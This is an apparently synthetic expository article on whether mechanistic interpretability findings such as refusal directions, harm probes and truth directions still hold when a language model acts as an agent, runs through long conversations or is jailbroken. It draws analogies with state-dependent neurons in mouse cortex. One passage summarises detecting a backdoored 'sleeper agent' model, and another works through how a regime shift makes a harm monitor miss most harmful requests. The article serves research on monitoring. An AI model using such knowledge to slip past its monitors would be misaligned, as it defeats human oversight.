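# Do interpretability findings from simple prompts hold when a language model acts as an agent or is attacked?

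## What it means for an interpretability finding to transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks, today mostly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training sets the model's weights, which can number in the billions, and no engineer writes the procedures those weights carry out. Researchers try to recover some of these procedures. They ask where in the network a fact becomes available, which parts produce a refusal, or whether some internal quantity separates true statements from false ones. Much of the motive is safety, because an internal sign of deception would be most useful when the model's own words are unreliable.

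Many of these findings come from short, harmless prompts, because short prompts make for clean experiments. But people run the same models in quite different situations. A *regime* is a kind of situation that a model runs in, such as short chat, long conversation, very long documents, tool use (in which the model issues commands to other software), safety tests, and jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse). The origin of the text also matters. Text is *on-policy* if the studied model produced it and *off-policy* if it came from elsewhere, and an experiment on one kind doesn't show whether a finding holds for the other.

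A finding *transfers* if it holds in one regime and remains true in another, with the model's weights unchanged. Whether a mechanism found in one model also exists in a second is a related but separate problem, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of it. A finding can fail to transfer even though the weights are fixed, because most findings describe the network's intermediate activations, which depend on the input.

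### Objects and tools

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, much of the research concerns the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update at layer ℓ, leaving out a normalising step, as

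h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attention (Attn) moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each token separately, and h′ is the stream after attention has added its output. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", attention can bring information from "Eiffel Tower" to the word "in", where the vector has to favour "Paris" as the next token by the last layer. Because the stream is a sum, anything earlier in the input can add a term to it. The basic reason a finding may fail to transfer is that a page of tool descriptions or forty turns of conversation will add terms that a five-word prompt does not.

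A *direction* is a line in activation space along which a concept, such as truth or refusal, appears to vary. The simplest way to find one is a difference in means. For refusal, a researcher collects activations at a fixed layer and token position, some from prompts that the model refuses and some from comparable prompts that it answers, and subtracts one average from the other:

r = mean(h | model refuses) − mean(h | model complies)

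The dot product h·r then gives a score for any new activation. A request for a phishing email should score higher than a request for a birthday invitation.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to read off a property. The common linear form is logistic regression,

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a learned direction, b a learned constant, and p the estimated probability that the property is present, for instance that a film review is favourable. Someone also has to choose a threshold to turn the score into a decision.

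Directions and probes only describe activations, while other tools change them as the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction, h + αr. If r affects refusal, a large enough α should make the model decline even the birthday invitation. *Ablation* removes a component or direction to see what depends on it. For a single direction, this means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it, h − (h·r / ‖r‖²) r, and checking whether the model still refuses the phishing email. *Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another to find which of them cause an output. A researcher might save the layer 5 activation from the run on "The Colosseum is in", insert it into the run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and see whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

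A *circuit* is a set of model components that together perform an identifiable computation. The textbook example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence by, for example, predicting C after A B C A B. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the first B. At the second B, a later head attends to the position holding that information and copies its token, C, as the prediction. Few circuits are this clear-cut. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, and components outside it may handle edge cases. Those edge cases may make up most of the inputs when a model acts as an agent or is attacked.

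Last, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, each meant to have one meaning. One feature might be active when a text confesses an earlier mistake. The SAE turns the activation h into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds h from that list. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large corpus, where D(z) is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding and the second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero. The average runs over some particular body of text, so the features are fitted to that text from the start.

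### Three different claims

The claim that a lie detector "transfers" to long conversations could mean three things. The weakest is that the information is still *decodable*, so a new probe trained on labelled activations from those conversations can recover it. A stronger claim is that the *same readout* still works, with the old direction and threshold. A different kind of claim is that the component still plays the *same causal role*, so steering, ablating or patching it has the same effect as before. Each claim needs its own experiment, because the first can hold when the second fails, and the second can hold when the third fails.

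If a concept lies along a different direction in the new setting, a newly trained probe can still decode it even though the original probe fails. The original direction may even reverse, so that false statements score higher than true ones, as happens to some truth directions during a conversation.

A less obvious failure leaves the direction intact, and the field's usual metric, AUROC (or AUC), does not detect it. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so it does not depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

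Suppose a probe for harmful requests produces scores that are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for benign requests and mean 4 for harmful ones. The AUROC for two such distributions with means d apart is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so here it is 0.998. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign requests and 95% of harmful ones. If a new regime lowers every score by 1.5, the means are still 4 apart and the AUROC within that regime is still 0.998, but the harmful scores now have mean 2.5 and only 57% of them exceed the threshold.

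| Situation | Threshold | Benign requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | AUROC within the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original regime | 2.33 | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| All scores 1.5 lower | 2.33 | 0.006% | 57% | 0.998 |
| All scores 1.5 higher | 2.33 | 20% | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| All scores 1.5 lower, new threshold | 0.83 | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |

A shift of this kind can occur if the new regime simply adds the same vector Δ to every activation, which moves every score by w·Δ. Recomputing the difference-in-means direction in the new regime would give the same direction as before, because Δ appears in both averages and cancels. The AUROC within the new regime would also be unchanged, yet the monitor would miss 43% of harmful requests instead of 5%. Computing the AUROC on an equal mix of the two regimes does little to reveal the problem, since it is still 0.989. Moving the threshold to 0.83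 restores the original performance, and setting it requires only benign examples from the new regime.

A readout can also work perfectly well on something that the model does not use. Linear probes recover parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with more than 97% accuracy. Yet when Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the information that such probes exploit, BERT's ability to predict words barely changed. (Barez and colleagues add a caution: an unchanged output may only mean that the model holds a second copy elsewhere.)

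A detector can work even if the direction it uses does not drive the behaviour it detects. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as the year 2024. MacDiarmid's team built a direction from little more than the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or by "no". Scores along that direction identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, but the result does not show that the direction drives the behaviour.

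When a language model acts as an agent or is attacked, its early layers may still write the same signal of a harmful request into the residual stream as they do on simple prompts, while the later layers that determine whether it refuses respond to something else. A probe would then detect the signal equally well, but steering along the probe's direction would no longer change whether the model refuses. Testing whether a finding about refusal transfers to a model with tools therefore requires an intervention as well as a probe.

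The causal role can also transfer when the readout does not. After the uniform shift in the table, adding αr might still push the model towards refusal as before, even though the old threshold no longer works. Which claim matters depends on how the finding is used. A team that can label new data and retrain needs only decodability. A monitor already in service needs the same readout, and a safeguard that works by steering needs the causal role.

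### What supports a claim about untested prompts

Nobody can test every prompt, so any claim about a regime is an inference from tested prompts to untested ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that the statistical theory of cause and effect already supplies rules for such inferences. They sort interpretability claims by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation and use refusal as their running example.

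The bottom rung is association. If p(y | h) differs from p(y), then knowing the activation h changes the probability of refusal y, and a researcher may say that refusal is decodable at this layer. This does not establish that the model computes refusal there. On the second rung, the researcher sets the activation to some value h̃ and measures p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" marks an intervention. This supports the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues explicitly say that it does not support extending the claim to novel jailbreaks.

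The top rung concerns counterfactual questions about a single run, such as whether a prompt that jailbroke the model would have produced a refusal if an activation had been different. Even a good answer applies only to that run. Extending it to other runs requires a structural model, which states explicitly which variables determine which.

Better causal evidence is therefore not enough for a finding to transfer to a new regime, and two further conditions matter. The first is *identifiability*, which requires that the data rule out rival explanations that fit the tested prompts equally well. Suppose the harmful requests in the training set are all rude and the harmless ones are all polite. No probe or steering experiment on those prompts can then distinguish a harm direction from a rudeness direction, and the difference will show up only on other prompts, such as a polite harmful request.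 Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. The solution is to use data in which the concept varies while the features that usually accompany it stay fixed.

The second condition is *transportability*, a concept Pearl developed with Elias Bareinboim. A causal effect measured in one setting carries over to another if one can state how the settings differ and justify applying the effect despite those differences. For a refusal direction found in short chats, that would mean stating what tool use changes inside the model and giving reasons to think those changes don't affect how the direction leads to refusal.

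Joshi and colleagues advise researchers to name the quantity they are estimating and the intervention they used. For a steering vector, they want evidence that the effect recurs on other distributions of prompts and is confined to the concept in question. For a component found by patching, they want tests of necessity (whether the behaviour fails without it) as well as sufficiency. Their pilot review of 50 papers suggests that the advice is needed. About half of the 186 claims they reviewed could be read as claiming more than the method supported, and a recurring pattern was generalising from a single distribution. They count these only as potential gaps, because a verb like "encodes" may just be the field's usual wording.

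Neel Nanda and colleagues take a more pragmatic view. They argue that progress should be measured by success on well-chosen proxy tasks and that a full causal explanation is optional. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if whatever produced it also operates beyond the proxy, and they cite probes built on SAE features that failed when the input distribution changed. The reply is fair, but they have not yet shown that their own framework can predict such failures. They leave that to future work, and they list as an open question whether transportability criteria can predict which prompts a model edit will affect. For now, the framework mainly helps researchers decide what to measure, and they still have to measure it in the setting the claim is about.

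### Two early illusions

The problem predates chat assistants. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried a standard method for finding out what a neuron (one coordinate of an activation) stands for, which is to run many sentences through the model and look at the ten that activate the neuron most. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the answer changed with the dataset, even though the model stayed the same. On questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. On a sample of novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

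Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets, so the patterns were real. But neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, and random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and within a region sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The ten sentences of a dataset that lie furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one corner of its region and share a theme. Some directions were still consistent within a single dataset. For 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they examined, depending on the dataset, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation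 increased. This held in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for only 7.4% of pairs. They therefore distinguish *global* concept directions, which keep their meaning everywhere, from *dataset-level* ones, which have a meaning only in the region where that dataset lies.

They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) later took up this point by drawing its prompts from a deliberately mixed corpus. It also studies only neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still return for a neuron that activates most strongly in only one kind of text.

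Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that an explanation more precise than a neuron's label can fail in the same way. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. Then they simplified the vectors that the second layer uses to decide where to attend, keeping only the few dimensions that varied most across 1,000 training strings. Researchers often inspect simplified versions like this to work out a model's algorithm.

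When reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably. The reduction preserved coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost the finer structure that the original needed for these patterns. An analyst relying on the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

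A simplified model can also lead an analyst to overrate the original. Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend only to its top-scoring bracket, a change that uses no training data. The simplified model matched the original everywhere except on brackets nested more deeply than in the training data, where it did slightly better.

These networks were tiny, but a somewhat larger one trained on Java code showed a similar gap when tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was widest where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head, apparently an induction head, cut agreement with the original model on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. Deeper nesting within Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because the surrounding text in human-written code also indicates which bracket comes next. Friedman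 and colleagues think that fitting the simplification on more varied data would help in some cases. It would not help with a feature that accounts for little of the variation in the activations but that the model depends on when the input is unusual.

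## Neurons in mouse cortex whose tuning changes when the animal runs

Neuroscientists have faced a version of this problem in animals. For years, most studies of rodent vision used anaesthetised animals, so the recordings could not show how the same neurons respond when the animal is awake and moving. Tang, Zylberberg and colleagues, in *Stimulus type shapes the topology of cellular functional networks*, start from the observation that anatomical connections are relatively fixed over the short time it takes to sense something, while the functional interactions between neurons can vary. Recording from a mouse as it starts to run therefore tests whether findings about a biological network still hold when its activity changes but its connections stay nearly the same.

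### Tuning curves and gain

Vision researchers often test neurons with a drifting grating, a pattern of stripes that moves across a screen. A neuron's *tuning curve* shows how its average response varies with some property of the stimulus, here the direction in which the stripes move. The neuron's preferred direction is the one that produces the largest response. A direction-selective neuron responds mainly to one direction. An orientation-selective neuron responds to stripes at a particular angle whichever way they drift, so its curve has two peaks 180 degrees apart.

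*Gain* is a multiplier on the response. If running speed v changes only the gain, the response to direction θ is

r(θ, v) = g(v) f(θ)

and the tuning curve f keeps its shape at every speed.

In the classic study, *Modulation of Visual Responses by Behavioral State in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Niell and Stryker (2010) recorded from the primary visual cortex of head-fixed mice as they stood or ran on a freely rotating ball. When a mouse began to run, most neurons more than doubled their firing in response to visual stimuli. Their spontaneous firing and selectivity stayed the same, and their tuning resembled what earlier studies had measured under anaesthesia. The lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, showed no such increase, so the effect did not begin in the eye.

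The neurons therefore kept their tuning when the mouse ran, and only the scale of their responses changed. A readout with a fixed threshold can still fail, because a weak stimulus during running can produce as many spikes as a strong one at rest. More firing also does not always mean better information about the stimulus. *Reduced neural activity but improved coding in rodent higher-order visual cortex* (Christensen and Pillow, 2022) measured both in six visual areas and found that, in higher-order areas, running can reduce firing while improving coding.

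### Separate gains within one neuron

Suppose instead that running multiplies a neuron's responses to different stimuli by different amounts. The invented numbers below are for a neuron that responds to stripes drifting right or left.

| State | Response to rightward | Response to leftward | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 6 | 4 | Right |
| Running, both × 2 | 12 | 8 | Right |
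| Running, right × 1.5, left × 3 | 9 | 12 | Left |
| Running, right × 3, left × 1.5 | 18 | 6 | Right |

Uniform gain leaves the ratio of the two responses at 1.5. Separate gains change the ratio, and in the third row the preferred direction reverses. The change is milder in the last row, where the preferred direction stays the same but the preference becomes twice as strong.

Mayer and Młynarski (2026), in *Subunit-specific behavioral modulation of sensory tuning in the visual cortex*, looked for separate gains in public calcium imaging recordings from the Allen Brain Observatory. Calcium imaging tracks a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron fires. The mice watched gratings drift in eight directions while a sensor logged their running speed. Mayer and Młynarski divided speeds from 0 to 20 cm/s into eight equal bins and averaged each neuron's signal for every combination of direction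 and speed. This gave a table of 64 responses per neuron, each based on 14 seconds of data on average.

They then described each table as a sum of *subunits*, each tuned to a single direction and each with its own *modulator*, a curve that shows how its gain depends on speed. Because every subunit covers one direction, the fitted response to direction k at speed v reduces to

R̂(k, v) = s_k² m_k(v)²

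where s_k sets the weight of the subunit, m_k is its modulator, and the squares keep both factors from going negative. With eight free subunits this formula could reproduce any table of responses exactly. A penalty on the size of the weights and modulators, much like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, pushes the fit towards a few subunits. The result was two significant subunits for 753 neurons and one for 671. In 83% of the neurons with two, the subunits were 180 degrees apart, which is ordinary orientation selectivity.

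Noise alone would make any two fitted modulators look somewhat different, so Mayer and Młynarski tested whether the two modulators in a neuron really differ. For each neuron with two subunits, they simulated 1,000 versions in which running affected both subunits equally. To make each version, they shuffled the data across speeds, which removed the real effect of running but kept the neuron's direction tuning and the amount of data in each bin. They then multiplied the responses by the average of the two fitted modulators. For the real neuron and each simulated version, they looked for the single curve that correlated best with both modulators. A neuron passed the test at p = 0.01 if this correlation was lower than in 99% of its simulations, which meant that one shared modulator described it poorly.

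Roughly 260 of the 753 neurons (about 35%) passed. If all 753 had shared modulators and the simulations were accurate, seven or eight would have passed by chance.

At p = 0.1 the proportion rises to 90%, but this is much weaker evidence of changed tuning, because 55% of the neurons lie between the two thresholds. Those neurons differ only modestly from their own simulations, so a small bias in the simulations could have put them there. Chance alone would account for only about 75 neurons. One possible source of bias is the shared modulator, which is an average of two noisy fits. Some of the noise in those fits becomes a real, shared signal in the simulation, so the simulated pairs may agree more closely than they should. Almost every real neuron would then score a little low. Mayer and Młynarski describe the patterns that pass only at 0.05 as noisier and less distinct, and conclude that at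 least about a third of the neurons change their tuning.

The 35% counts all neurons whose two gains differ, so it includes mild changes like the last row of the table as well as reversals. On average, the stronger subunit was 3.36 times as strong as the weaker one, although the most common ratio was 1, and a much weaker subunit would need a very large boost to overtake the stronger one. The sample is also highly selected. Mayer and Młynarski required data in every bin, a good fit, clear direction tuning and a significant effect of speed, and the pass rates they report for these four filters multiply to about 9% of the recorded cells. After a further filter on the amount of data, 1,693 neurons from 100 sessions remained.

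Running itself may not be the cause. Attention, arousal and head movements also tend to change when a mouse runs, and Mayer and Młynarski cannot fully separate their effects from those of running. They also show that separate gains can arise from the way neurons are connected, without any special mechanism. Suppose that during running, one neuron's response to rightward stripes rises from 6 to 9, and another's response to leftward stripes rises from 4 to 12. Each has uniform gain and a fixed preference. A third neuron that adds their outputs will respond exactly as in the third row of the table, and its preference will switch from rightward to leftward.

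These tuning changes could be useful, whether or not they are a by-product. In simulations, Mayer and Młynarski decoded the direction of the stripes and the running speed from small populations of model neurons. Orientation-selective neurons with a shared modulator could not distinguish opposite directions, however many neurons there were. With separate modulators, they did almost as well as direction-selective neurons on direction and better on speed. But the decoder was given how each neuron's tuning depends on speed, and it estimated direction and speed together. Direction stayed decodable, in the sense used for probes, but a decoder that was fitted to the tuning of standing mice and ignored speed would misread any neuron whose preference reversed.

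### How running changes a neuron's response to the same input

Those recordings show that responses change, but not what happens inside the cell. In *Cellular Mechanisms Underlying Behavioral State-Dependent Bidirectional Modulation of Motor Cortex Output*, Schiemann, Puggioni and colleagues (2015) recorded the membrane potential, the voltage across a cell's membrane, in 45 neurons of layer 5B, an output layer of motor cortex. A neuron fires when this potential reaches a threshold, so its firing depends on both the average potential and how much it fluctuates.

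Movement reduced the fluctuations in most of the neurons. In 17 of them the average potential also fell by about 1 mV, and firing dropped from 6.4 to 2.8 spikes per second. In 24 others the average rose from −52.4 to −47.9 mV, which more than made up for the smaller fluctuations, and firing increased from 5.7 to 12.9 spikes per second. The remaining four did not change significantly.

A simplified calculation shows why this alters a neuron's input-output function as well as its background rate. Suppose that while the mouse is at rest, a neuron's membrane potential is normally distributed around a mean 10 mV below threshold, with a standard deviation of 5 mV. An input that adds 4 mV raises the mean to 6 mV below threshold, so the potential is above threshold 12% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 4 mV, this drops to 7%. If the mean also rises by 3 mV, it becomes 23%. The same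 input can therefore have roughly half or twice its usual effect without any change in the synapse.

Schiemann and colleagues tested this by injecting identical currents into neurons at rest and during movement. During movement, the probability of a spike fell to about 0.6 times its resting value in five neurons of the suppressed group and rose to about 1.7 times in six of the enhanced group. The samples are small, and current injected at the cell body bypasses the branches where most inputs arrive, but the experiment provides causal evidence, which recordings alone cannot.

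Much of the increase depended on noradrenaline, a *neuromodulator* (a chemical that alters how neurons respond to their other inputs). When Schiemann and colleagues blocked its receptors, the share of neurons that fired more during movement fell from 53% to 12.5%, and the mice's control of the opposite forelimb got worse. Neurons stayed in the same group, enhanced or suppressed, from one bout of movement to the next. But neither a neuron's basic electrical properties nor its cell class predicted its group, so the researchers had to record it during movement to find out.

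Behavioural state can also affect visual cortex through specific pathways, whose different effects a single measure of arousal would not capture. Ährlund-Richter, Osako and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct roles of prefrontal subregion feedback to the primary visual cortex*, imaged the same neurons in mouse visual cortex with and without feedback from two prefrontal areas. Feedback from the anterior cingulate cortex strengthened the encoding of visual stimuli, and did so more as arousal increased. Feedback from the orbitofrontal cortex weakened the encoding of high-contrast stimuli, and the visual responses of its fibres rose steeply only when arousal was high.

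### Connections and influences that depend on state

If a single neuron's response depends on state, a wiring diagram may predict a network's activity better in some states than in others. In the preprint *State-Dependent Organization of Microscale Functional Circuitry in Visual Cortex*, Biswas, Wickrama Senevirathne and colleagues (2026) used calcium recordings from more than 57,000 mouse neurons to infer which neurons influence which. They compared these functional connections with synapses visible under an electron microscope in the same tissue. According to the preprint's first abstract, the number of synapses between two neurons predicted the strength of their functional connection at both low and high arousal, but less well at high arousal, in an analysis of 6,597 pairs.

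Relying on this result would be unwise, because the later abstract omits it and instead reports that pairs with an inferred connection were 3.6 times as likely to share a synapse. The abstracts also differ on the most prominent pathway between layers at high arousal, which ran from layer 4 to layer 5 in the first and from layer 6 to layer 5 in the later one. Both versions describe circuits that differ between arousal states, but the specific differences seem to depend on the analysis.

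Akella, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, studied what drives each neuron in each brain state. They used Allen Institute recordings of 25 mice that watched a 30-second film clip many times. They inferred the brain's state from local field potentials, voltage signals that reflect the combined activity of many cells, rather than sorting the data by running speed. For this they used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a system is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own typical pattern of measurements, and estimates when the system switches between them.

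The model identified three states, dominated by high frequencies, low frequencies or neither, and each lasted about 1.5 seconds on average. Mice moved more and had larger pupils in the high-frequency state, but running was a worse indicator of the state than pupil size or facial movement, partly because a mouse's pupils can widen while it stands still. Classifying mice as running or not running therefore only approximated these states.

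Akella and colleagues then fitted a separate regression in each state. For a single neuron, leaving out a constant and time lags, the model has the form

expected firing rate = exp(β_s · x)

where x lists features of the film, the mouse's movements and activity elsewhere in the visual cortex, and β_s holds the weights for state s. They kept the sequence of states fixed during this step, so the regression could not redraw the states to improve its own predictions.

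Across 3,923 neurons, the full model explained 27% of the variance in activity on single trials. In a separate analysis that controlled for other factors, the state by itself contributed only 3%. The state had a larger effect on which inputs predicted a neuron's activity. In the low-frequency state, no category of input explained more than 10% of the variance for 53% of neurons. In the high-frequency state, the film was the main driver of around 40% of those neurons. The average activity of a whole visual area showed a similar shift. Film and movements together explained 16% of its variance in the low-frequency state. Adding internal brain activity raised the variance explained by 39 percentage points in that state, compared with 14 in the high-frequency state.

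Akella and colleagues tested the predictions on held-out data, so these differences are unlikely to be mere overfitting, but they are still only associations. State-conditioned regression needs only recordings, and it can reveal a change in weights that a single model fitted to all the data would average away. Researchers can likewise fit a separate readout for each regime of a language model.

### How far the analogy with language models goes

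*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) says that steering can be seen as "a form of artificial neuromodulation", because it adjusts the strength of internal variables without changing what the model knows. More broadly, mouse cortex and language models both have fixed wiring, at least over short periods, and function that varies with state.

Normalisation in a transformer can act as a uniform gain. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP step. If a long context adds enough unrelated material to double the vector's length, the next step receives every earlier component at half its former strength. That would preserve the components' relative sizes, as running did in Niell and Stryker's neurons. However, the MLP that follows is nonlinear, so its response to the added material can strengthen one signal and weaken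 another.

Two recent experiments found context-dependent effects of this selective kind inside language models. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), the same small change to a neuron's activation had almost the same direct effect on the output across seven settings, with average cosine similarities above 0.99 (1 means an identical direction). After later layers had processed the change, the similarities were only 0.53 to 0.78. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, took inspiration from brain regions that serve several tasks. In two models, they edited an early activation to switch which fact the model extracted from a description of a graph, while keeping the written instruction the same. The same attention heads then responded to different facts and influenced later components differently. Both experiments studied language models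 rather than mice, but neither shows how a refusal direction behaves in an agent.

The differences between mouse cortex and a language model are at least as important as the similarities. A transformer has no noradrenaline or other neuromodulator. Its state consists entirely of its context and the activations it computes from that context, so the same weights and tokens give the same activations, apart from rounding error. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, call brains and language models fundamentally different memory systems, and note that the models allow unusually direct and repeatable manipulation.

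Interpretability researchers can control their experiments much more closely than neuroscientists can. The mice in the Allen recordings ran when they chose to, so Mayer and Młynarski had to discard datasets with too little data for some combination of speed and direction. They also could not separate running from arousal with certainty. With a language model, a researcher can record every activation, ask the same question with and without forty pages of tool output before it, and rerun either version as often as needed. Activation patching can then test which differences affect the answer.

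The mouse work suggests hypotheses about language models, but it isn't evidence that they behave in the same way. When a probe's scores change in a new regime, the cause may be a uniform rescaling or a change in what the probe responds to, and a new threshold can fix only the rescaling. Labels such as "chat" and "agent" may correspond only loosely to the states that matter inside the model, just as running did to the states of the visual cortex. The 35% figure describes a selected group of neurons in mice, and there is no reason to expect a similar proportion among the features of a transformer. *Running modulates primate and rodent visual cortex differently* (Liska, Rowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pattern in rodents does not simply carry over even to primates, whose brains are far more like a mouse's than any transformer is.

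## Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, among others, found that a single direction in large language models separates simple true statements from false ones, and other researchers have built lie detectors on such truth directions. Much of that work used isolated statements. In a conversation, a truth direction would reverse if it started to score false answers above true ones. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth direction keeps its meaning as a conversation goes on, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Their main model was the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight family from Google.

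### The margin score

The experiments use yes/no questions with known answers. A language model drafted the questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became correct, and the researchers filtered them by hand. Because "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, a probe cannot succeed by favouring one of them. *Generic* questions cover basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model itself ("Are you a large language model?"). *Context-relevant* questions concern the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

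Lampinen and colleagues ran each question through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. Supplying both answers let them see how the model represents the wrong one as well as the right one. They then fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer is factual.

Let φ(q, a) be the probe's raw score for answer a to question q (the quantity w·h + b), with a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the other one. The margin over a set of questions is

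margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

The invented scores below illustrate how a truth direction behaves for two questions before and after a conversation in which the assistant comes to claim it is conscious.

| Question (factual answer) | When | Factual answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? (No) | Before | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Are you without feelings? (Yes) | Before | 1 | −1 | 2 |
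| Do you experience qualia? (No) | After | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Are you without feelings? (Yes) | After | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The margin falls from 5 to −2, even though the probe still ranks the answers to one of the two questions correctly. A margin can therefore be negative without every question having reversed. The uniform shift from the first section can't explain a negative margin, because it would cancel in each difference. For the same reason, changing the threshold can't fix one.

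### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues fitted the probe only on questions with nothing before them. They then put a short scripted exchange before held-out questions. In the script, the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every answer. The assistant plays along, denying that the Fortune 500 are US companies and claiming that the Earth is larger than the sun.

The announcement alone greatly weakened the probe's separation of factual from non-factual answers to unrelated science questions. After the two example answers, the separation reversed. A direction for ethics, found the same way, also reversed. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B model showed the same pattern for both directions, but with more noise.

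A model that gives wrong answers on request may still represent the right ones. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had detected which answer the situation called for rather than which answer was true. In ordinary use the two are nearly always the same, because developers train chat models to answer truthfully. The first section described the same identifiability problem for harm and rudeness.

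To separate the real answer from the requested one, they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set and labelled them by the real answer. A direction that tracks the requested answer would misclassify these examples. The conversation experiments use this more robust probe.

### Generic facts hold and the topic reverses

Two conversations provided the main test. One was part of a published exchange between a researcher and another model about whether the model is conscious. The other was a role play in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers placed both texts in Gemma's context as though Gemma had written them.

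In both cases the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the conversation's topic turned negative. The answers that Gemma itself preferred changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
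| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The chakras result is the more convincing of the two. Whether a language model has experiences is disputed, so "correct" on the consciousness questions means matching the researchers' label. They included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous. The table also shows some effect on the generic questions, with accuracy about the model's identity falling to 63.3% in the conversation where the assistant becomes a god.

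Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer to study partly by how well the probe classified generic questions in these same conversations. That choice favours the finding that the probe still classifies generic facts correctly, but other layers gave much the same pattern. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, where truth first became reliably decodable, and persisted in the later layers.

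Testing a monitor with general-knowledge control questions would therefore have revealed no problem in either conversation. This is a difficulty for the detection methods covered in a later section.

The researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, since replaying another model's words might seem artificial. They repeated the user's messages, changing them only to fit Gemma's replies, and the topic margin reversed in a similar way. However, the evidence comes from only a few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions.

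### Arguments, corrections and stories

If the reversal came from information gradually building up in the context, it should be slow to undo. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the truth scores for the topic swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.

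A single correction also had a large effect. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message telling the assistant that it had been under evaluation and should report anything problematic in its replies, followed by a reply in which the assistant criticised its earlier ones. The topic margin moved most of the way back but remained below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions also shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

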